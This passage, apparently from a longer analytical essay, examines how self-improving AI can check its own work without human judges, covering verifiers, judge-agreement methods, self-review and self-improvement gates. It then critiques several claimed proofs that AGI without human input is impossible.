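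*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under close human supervision, then wrote a new kernel and a proof that the kernel is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the exact strength of this assumption: Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with an axiom about infinitely many extremely large sets. Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the checking has to stop at an assumption, as it does for human mathematicians.

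### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most questions have no formal proof, but a learner can still learn something by comparing several judges. In 1979 the statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene studied how to measure doctors' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Their method begins with a guess at the right answers, for instance by majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each doctor is wrong. The next guess gives more weight to the more reliable doctors, and the process repeats until the estimates settle.

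A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose three judges, A, B and C, answer many yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and the judges make their errors independently. If judge i is right with probability pᵢ, let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

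pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ),

and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives aᵢaⱼ.

Suppose A and B agree on 74 per cent of the questions, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third leaves

a_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So a_A is 0.8, which means A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C, even though nobody knows the correct answer to any of the questions.

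The method needs at least three judges, since two give only one agreement rate from which to work out two accuracies. It also has to assume that the judges are better than chance, because accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce the same agreement rates as 90, 80 and 70 per cent. In 2014 Fabio Parisi and colleagues extended the approach to larger groups by showing how to rank many classifiers from the pattern of their agreements.

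### Judges that share their mistakes

The method can fail badly when judges share their errors, so Neely and Cole's objection to consensus among models is their soundest point about machine checking. Suppose judges A and B learned from the same faulty textbook, so they always give the same answer and are right only 60 per cent of the time. C learned elsewhere and is right 90 per cent of the time. A and B each agree with C on 58 per cent of questions. The method then rates A and B as perfect and C, the best of the three, as right only 58 per cent of the time.

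Asking more questions would not help, because the three judges would produce the same pattern of answers if A and B really were perfect and C really were right 58 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth judge gives six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, so some shared errors will make the equations inconsistent. But if all four judges learned from the textbook and each misremembers parts of it independently, the equations will be consistent and the method will measure how well each judge remembers the textbook.

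Detecting shared errors requires information beyond the answers themselves, but that information need not come from a person. If a machine could settle 50 of the questions by experiment, it would find that A and B got about 30 right and C about 45, which would reveal the textbook's errors. Judges that rely on different instruments are also less likely to share errors.

### Models that check their own answers

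The problem of shared errors is especially severe when a model reviews its own work, because the author and the reviewer have learned the same things. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that the language models of the time largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse by trying. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, report that almost every new system they cover bases its self-criticism on an external signal, such as the results of running code or looking up documents.

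A model can become less accurate by reviewing its own answers, because it may spoil more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. A more accurate model has more right answers to spoil. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and its review corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers but spoils 10 per cent of its right ones. It gains 6 percentage points and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 78 per cent.

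Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own output for ten rounds. The amount of change fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round got them making progress again.

Self-checking can still work when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. In 2024 Yuda Song and colleagues studied this "generation–verification gap", which is how much a model improves by favouring the answers that it scores highly itself. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time, and its own check accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Then 64 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If the check accepted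 right and wrong answers equally often, that figure would stay at 40 per cent.

Song and colleagues found that the gap, relative to the room left for improvement, grew with the computing power used to train the model. It was close to zero for factual recall, as one would expect, since a model that doesn't know a date usually won't recognise the correct one either. Repeated rounds of self-improvement soon stopped helping.

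### From proof checkers down to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues put the signals that a self-improving system can use in order of reliability, with the most reliable at the top:

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers | They cover few questions |
| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Faulty work can pass |
| Learned judges | A model trained to grade answers | The judge's own competence sets the ceiling |
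| Intrinsic signals | A model's confidence, or its agreement with itself | They are the easiest to game |

They report that systems with more reliable signals have shown stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. But the less reliable signals, near the bottom of the table, apply to far more tasks.

The survey describes all these signals as substitutes for human judgement, but machine checks of proofs are probably better than human ones. Three papers from OpenAI's October release that came without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. In other fields, systems still depend on people to set the standard. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) find in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems rely on external benchmarks and human-designed criteria.

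### Why no gate is perfect

A machine that rewrites its own program has to decide which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic procedure can always decide correctly. The procedure, which the paper calls a "gate", is a program V that takes the machine's current program, p, and a proposed replacement, q. It always halts and either accepts or rejects q. To keep the proof simple, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A replacement is an improvement if it scores higher than the current program.

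Suppose some gate accepted every improvement and nothing else. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now let q be a program that runs the gate on p and on q's own text and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It scores 0, so the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

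The gate is wrong either way, so a perfect gate can't exist. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program such as q can work with its own text. The argument is closely related to the halting proof, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that they use classical tools. It applies not just to the simple score but to any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and is higher for some programs than for others.

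Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways around the result. No randomized gate can keep its chance of error to a third or less on every pair of programs. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The task remains impossible even if the machine only has to find one improvement in a list that contains some, instead of judging every proposal.

The theorem rules out a gate that accepts every good change and rejects every bad one. A gate can meet either requirement alone by accepting everything or rejecting everything. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a more useful compromise, changes its own code only after it finds a proof that the change will help. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a change that fails to help, but it misses infinitely many changes that would help.

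### Gates with a time limit

The proof relies on programs that may run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues show that a perfect gate is possible if a program's output counts only when it is produced within T steps, and the gate considers only a fixed number of proposals. The gate runs each proposal for T steps and picks the first that beats the current program. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole gate before it could do the opposite, and that takes more than T steps.

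This gate is perfect only for the time-limited score, which can diverge from the true score. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count, so its time-limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update then makes one task fast but breaks another. The gate accepts it because the time-limited score rises to 1, even though the true score falls to 9. After the gate accepts five such updates, both scores are 5 and the program can no longer solve half of its tasks.

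Nothing in this example was designed to trick the gate. As a remedy, Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the losses. This takes more computing time but no human judge.

### Imperfect checks and human judges

A learner can improve even if the gate that decides which changes to keep is often wrong. Suppose that out of 100 proposed changes, 10 would each raise a machine's score by 5 points and 90 would each lower it by 2. The gate accepts half of the good changes and 5 per cent of the bad ones. If the effects simply add up, the machine gains 25 points from the good changes and loses 9 from the bad ones. This gate would not be reliable enough if one bad change could destroy the machine, but in that case a mistake by a human checker could destroy it too.

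Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove that improvement is undecidable in general, but they also construct self-improving programs in the same paper. Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it is a very unreliable filter, since harmful mutations often spread and useful ones often die out by chance.

Moser and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person. They present this as a reason to base decisions on something outside the loop, but it doesn't show that people can do what the theorem rules out for automatic procedures. If a computer could in principle simulate the person's judgement, the gate and the person together are equivalent to a program, and some q will defeat that program as long as the person always reaches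 a verdict. This holds even if the person remembers earlier cases, because the theorem also covers gates with memory.

If human judgement is not computable, as Penrose believes, the theorem does not apply to people, but that isn't evidence that they judge correctly. People also have limited time, so a committee that spent an hour testing each update would approve the same harmful series of updates as a program with the same time limit.

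### When a learner gives itself too much room

Checking on a limited sample of data can also fail because the learner has too many rules to choose from. The usual measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above a certain temperature" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single temperature yes or no but can't label a lower one yes and a higher one no. If a set of rules has an infinite VC dimension, it can fit some samples of any size whatever their labels are, so a good fit may not be evidence that a rule will work on new data.

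*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) applies this to learners that modify themselves. If the set of all rules such a learner could ever reach has a finite VC dimension, a certain number of examples is guaranteed to be enough to get it close to the best rule it could have, whatever source the examples come from. Otherwise, no number of examples guarantees this. A learner can lose the guarantee through a series of changes that each look like an improvement, for example by switching to ever more complicated curves that fit its data more closely.

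Their remedy is to accept a change only if the new version beats the old one on separate data by a set margin and stays within a family of rules whose capacity was limited in advance. Each accepted change then very probably lowers the true error rate by at least a fixed amount. If the learner starts with an error rate of 30 per cent, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10 per cent, and each change removes at least one percentage point, the learner can accept at most 20 changes.

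The learner must also be unable to weaken these conditions. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing them permanently, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to preserve the limit on capacity. They admit that this leads to a regress, since whatever protects the conditions must also be protected, and that they have not fully solved this problem.

None of this depends on people, since the separate data can come from an instrument and the limit on capacity applies whoever approves the changes. The guarantee is also much stronger than a learner needs, because it requires the same number of examples to be enough for every possible source. Solomonoff's error bound holds without any limit on capacity, because the bound can grow with the source's complexity. A machine with N bits of memory can also represent at most 2ᴺ different rules, so its VC dimension is at most N. For a large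 computer, that limit is far too high to be useful, so the learner would still need a stricter one or a preference for simple rules.

### Questions without an agreed test

Checks that don't involve people are weakest on tasks with no agreed right answer. Chen and colleagues give creative writing, dialogue and research taste as examples, and find that no current workaround is as reliable as running code.

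In research, a learner has to judge whether a plan is sound, and experiments and expert reviews can eventually test that judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals on which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. Deciding which questions deserve an answer is harder to test, because a system could pass every check on its work and still spend years on a question that has stopped mattering. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in" and argue that detecting it takes a point of view outside the system's own criteria. That could come from another machine or a change in the surroundings, but whether a question matters still depends on what someone or something wants.

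This problem is more acute for moral and political questions. Suppose a machine must advise a country whether to accept slower economic growth to protect a forest. Experiments and measurements can help it predict how each policy would affect incomes and wildlife, and consistency tests can show that two of its principles conflict. Neither can establish how much weight the forest should have, because many different answers are consistent and fit all the facts.

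Human approval isn't an agreed test of moral beliefs either, since people disagree about moral questions and have often changed their minds. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, people have no accepted way to detect them that a machine would lack. If moral truths depend on what people value, people are the only source of evidence about them. A machine with no information about people would have nothing to check its moral beliefs against, and Neely and Cole would be right on this subject. It would also have no way to check whether a joke is funny or a novel is moving, so a definition of AGI that includes pleasing human readers does require some information about them. A machine without that information could still learn physics, mathematics and engineering.

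## What a proof of impossibility would have to establish, and how existing attempts fare

A machine that knew nothing about people could not judge a joke, but nobody has shown that such gaps would stop it from becoming generally intelligent. A proof that it could never become so would have to meet five requirements, each of which guards against a mistake that is easy to make in this debate.

- The proof must set a standard of generality that humans meet. No program can learn to predict every computable sequence, but no person can either. If the standard is too high, the proof shows only that nobody is intelligent.
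- It must exclude human input without excluding the world. A model that trains only on its own output learns no new facts, but a robot with a camera isn't in that position. If a proof takes away every outside signal along with the people, the loss of the signal may explain the whole result.
- It must cover every algorithm. Model collapse, for instance, happens with some training recipes and not with others. The failure of one recipe leaves all the others open.
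- It must derive unrecoverable error from its premises. Neely and Cole describe a mistake that spreads and never gets corrected, but they don't prove that correction is impossible. An argument that assumes this has assumed its conclusion.
- It must either not apply to evolved brains or name something that they have and no machine could have. If the premises are equally true of brains, human intelligence is a counterexample.

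Meeting all five at once is hard. For instance, Moser and colleagues' theorem on self-improvement covers every automatic procedure for judging changes, but it rules out only a perfect procedure, which general intelligence doesn't require.

### The Ingenia Theorem

The most rigorous attempt is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive scientists and computer scientists. It aims to prove that building a human-like mind by machine learning is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required becomes infeasible as the problem gets larger.

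They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour at no cost. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, and both are strings of bits. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, at most K bits long, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance:

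Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that a human might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation in bits. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose a situation takes 100 bits and there are two possible behaviours, one of them appropriate. With a margin of 1/n², a program that is right 50.01 per cent of the time would pass. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability.

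According to the theorem, no method can do this in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n. The theorem assumes that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a round trip shorter than a given length exists. Most computer scientists believe the assumption, but it is unproven.

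The proof works by contradiction and starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of strings labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program gets every label right or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which is true. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

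Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could run it on the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If any program beat chance, a short, perfect program would have to exist. If none did after enough attempts, there would almost certainly be no such program. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which the assumption about NP rules out.

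### Human behaviour or any behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this argument. The reply later appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to whatever strings Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those strings. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. This is correct under the assumption about NP, but Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists already knew some easily computed rules are not learnable.

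To show how much the gap matters, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. No step of the proof changes, because none uses facts about humans. The proof would then show that machines cannot learn to classify ImageNet photographs, which they have done successfully since 2012. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

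Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that they allow only sources that a computer can sample quickly, not arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak because it still allows labels from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

A defender might add that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including a hash function. But learning becomes easier if the examples include the written steps, and if they leave them out, the task may be one that no intelligent being could do, such as predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply.

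Hirahara's paper reveals another weakness. In the cases it proves hard, a standard method for solving linear equations easily finds a rule that gets every label right. Deciding whether a much shorter program could do the same job is hard, so the difficulty comes from the length limit, K. An engineer with enough memory for the longer rule would not face it.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that existing AI systems are "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately, and that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. But a system can meet the theorem's standard by doing barely better than chance. A language model choosing between the real next sentence of a human conversation and a random sentence will be right far more than 50.01 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that ordinary human behaviour is not one of the hard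 sources, though it doesn't show that the model is human-like in every situation.

Even without these faults, the theorem would not show that artificial general intelligence without human input is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a suitable program exists and argue only that nobody could find it in a reasonable time. They also give Ingenia unlimited, perfect human data. If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would show that human data are not enough, which is a problem for Neely and Cole. It would not apply to a machine that learned from a camera and was not trained to imitate people.

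### Evolution and hard problems

Arguments of this type also have to explain how brains came about. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers the claim that producing beings with human-level language is intractable. Since physical processes on Earth did produce such beings, Guerzhoy concludes that either P = NP, which would mean computers can quickly solve every problem in NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened here.

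Another possibility is that the general problem is hard but evolution faced an easy case of it. Engineers might face an easy case too, and a proof of impossibility would have to show why they could not.

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to evolution, which did not work by learning from samples of human behaviour, so brains are not a counterexample to it. But a machine could also acquire intelligence without learning from such samples, as brains did.

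### The Infinite Choice Barrier

The Infinite Choice Barrier, the subject of three papers from 2025, is a much broader claim. *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, by ICBTheory, describes general intelligence as impossible "under certain epistemic conditions" and the obstacle as mathematical, not practical. The argument has three parts, on computability, entropy and complexity.

The central theorem is about policies, which are programs that answer every problem in some infinite collection. According to the theorem, for any policy and any amount of error, the policy's answer to at least one problem is off by at least that amount.

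For some collections of problems, such as deciding whether programs ever halt, every policy gets at least one problem wrong. This doesn't hold for all collections, since a short program can always add two whole numbers correctly.

The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's behaviour has a certain property (unless all programs have the property or none do). The proof applies the theorem to the property of being nearly optimal on every problem and concludes that no program has it. That doesn't follow, because a property can be undecidable in general and still hold for some programs. For example, no program can decide in every case whether another program always outputs 0, but it is easy to write a program that always outputs 0.

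Even where the theorem is true, a policy can fail on some problem and still be general. A doctor who would misdiagnose one rare disease can still practise general medicine. A policy that failed on one problem in a trillion would satisfy the theorem, and each policy could fail on a different problem. To show that machines are less general than people, the author would need to identify a class of problems that people can solve and no program can.

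The author suggests that people fill this gap by making decisions where an algorithm would go on computing forever, and concedes that they may decide wrongly. But a program can also stop early and risk being wrong, and its mistakes can't count against it if people's don't. A chess program with a minute left on its clock, for example, plays the best move it has found so far, without proving that the move is best.

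The theory also holds that a system with a fixed set of symbols cannot form new concepts, so a machine taught Newton's physics could never arrive at Einstein's idea of relative time. This confuses symbols with the concepts that can be built from them. Einstein explained relative time with the alphabet and mathematical notation that physicists already had, and a computer can store every physics book ever written using only 0 and 1. A machine might still fail to come up with relative time, but having a fixed set of symbols doesn't show that it would.

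The part about entropy concerns quantities with extreme values so common that they have no finite average. According to the theory, prediction and learning must fail for such quantities. For example, if a loss exceeds x million dollars with probability 1/x, for every x from 1 upwards, its average is infinite, but half of all losses are below two million dollars and only one in a hundred exceeds 100 million. A learner can estimate both of these proportions from past losses. Neither it nor a human economist could estimate the average, because no finite average exists.

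The paper on complexity argues that most real-world problems are incompressible, meaning that no description much shorter than the problem itself captures it. But Goldblum and colleagues showed that real data are usually compressible. Where data have no pattern, people cannot find one either.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith do name something that brains have and, in their view, machines cannot have. Rapaport reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

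1. A machine with human-level intelligence would have to be a software copy of the human brain and nervous system.
2. Making the copy would take a mathematical model that predicts how the original behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its history and not just on its last few steps.
4. No mathematical model can predict such a system accurately enough.
5. So nobody can build the machine.

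Their conclusion also covers animal intelligence and machines that use human data. According to the University at Buffalo, where Smith works, they think it is impossible to engineer a machine that could rival a crow.

The first step is doubtful because a machine could be intelligent without working like a brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers. A useful model can also leave out most detail. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the air in the balloon but not the position of every atom.

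Landgrebe and Smith also want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't meet that standard, and they have accidents. A fair comparison would count the serious accidents each kind of driver causes.

Complexity doesn't separate brains from machines either. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems nobody can fully model include steam engines and computers, which people build anyway. Large neural networks are another example. Engineers write the training procedure, not equations for what the finished network will do, and its abilities often surprise them. So the second step also fails, because people can make things whose behaviour they cannot predict.

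Their best point is that a learner trained once on a fixed sample will struggle when the world stops resembling that sample. They argue that no sample of conversations could represent all future ones. Smith adds that machines do well in settings with fixed rules, whereas the human brain discovers rules in open surroundings every day. No system has yet acquired a human range of skills that way without human data. But people also learn from a limited sample of conversations and cope by continuing to learn, which a machine could in principle do too.

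Landgrebe and Smith have an answer to Rapaport's objection that they show only the limits of current mathematics. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Their book adds that leading figures, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out such a revolution.

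Landgrebe and Smith appeal to authority, as Rapaport says, and the experts disagree. A textbook on complex systems that they cite describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that nobody will ever understand them. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. A proof would have to show that assuming a suitable model exists leads to a contradiction, as in the halting proof.

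### Hard in the worst case, easy in most cases

Results about hard problems usually concern the worst case. In a standard theory of learning, according to Hirahara and Nanashima's *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, a learner must succeed for every rule in a class, however the examples are chosen. But a robot has to cope with only one world, which may be much easier than the worst case.

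Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, a logical puzzle where the goal is to make every statement in a list true at once. Suppose someone is planning a dinner with conditions such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Carol and Dan can't both come". If each condition involves at most two guests, a computer can solve the puzzle quickly even for a very long guest list, because each choice forces others, as when leaving out Ann means inviting Bob. With three guests in a condition, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. So the general difficulty of SAT doesn't show that a particular dinner is hard to plan.

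Something similar helps explain why machine learning works at all. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) recalls Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant's proof that a method able to learn circuits in general would break modern cryptography. Practical systems avoid this problem because they predict probabilities and don't have to find a definite answer. Fortnow proves that if a model of a certain broad kind fits the output of a cryptographic random-number generator as well as possible, it will treat that output almost exactly like coin tosses.

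A learner can learn the rest of its data without solving the hard part. If a tenth of the messages a machine reads are securely encrypted, it can learn to predict the rest and treat every letter of the encrypted ones as equally likely. People do much the same when they overhear a language they don't know.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or of people. That is too strong, because cryptography relies on problems that are hard in typical cases, not only in the worst case. A generally intelligent machine would be unlikely to break a good code by thinking harder, but the same limit would apply to human intelligence.

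The same reasoning applies to a universal learner that is also fast. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* constructs a counterpart to Solomonoff's method that runs in polynomial time and predicts sequences from any source that is itself fast. The construction assumes that a computer can efficiently handle a certain problem about the shortest fast program for a given string. The learner could predict the output of any efficient random-number generator, including those that cryptography relies on, so no such learner exists if those generators are secure. This seriously limits universal learning, but people can't predict such generators either.

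### Possible in principle, impossible to build

The opposite mistake is to infer that something is feasible because it is possible. Van Rooij and colleagues rightly object to this, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

A simple program could hold a sensible conversation by looking up its replies in a table. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³¹ different conversations of 1,000 characters, so the table is finite and the program exists mathematically. But the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store the table. Solomonoff's predictor and the argument from simulating a brain have the same limitation. They count against a proof of theoretical impossibility but give no reason to expect a working machine by any particular date. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

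Even the usual line between tractable and intractable problems is a poor guide to what someone can build. For a problem of size 1,000, a method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10³⁰, which would take about 30,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second. A method that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only 1,024. In complexity theory, the first method counts as efficient and the second as exponential, because the comparison is about how they behave as n grows without limit. A brain has a fixed size, so the relevant number is the amount of computing needed to learn what a person can learn, and no theorem gives it.

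### What weaker claims would need

Critics of AGI without human input may have more success with a more limited claim. The table lists several such claims and the evidence each would need.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without human data is much more costly | Systems of both kinds trained to the same broad level, with the cost of any simulator included | No system has reached a broad level without human data, so there is nothing to compare |
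| It is too slow to be useful | Measurements of how much real experience a learner needs, and of how far robots working in parallel could shorten the wait | Robots have learned single skills in hours, but nobody has measured a broad range of skills |
| The result is unsafe to rely on | Rates of serious, undetected errors in unfamiliar situations, compared with those of systems that people supervise | KataGo's blind spot shows that superhuman skill can hide a serious error, but it gives no general rate |
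| It is impossible for one method | A theorem that states exactly what the method learns from and how it changes | For a model that only copies its own output, the data-processing inequality already rules out learning new facts about the world |
| It is impossible for a fast learner to predict every fast source | A proof that secure random-number generators exist | The claim follows if they do, and most cryptographers assume so |
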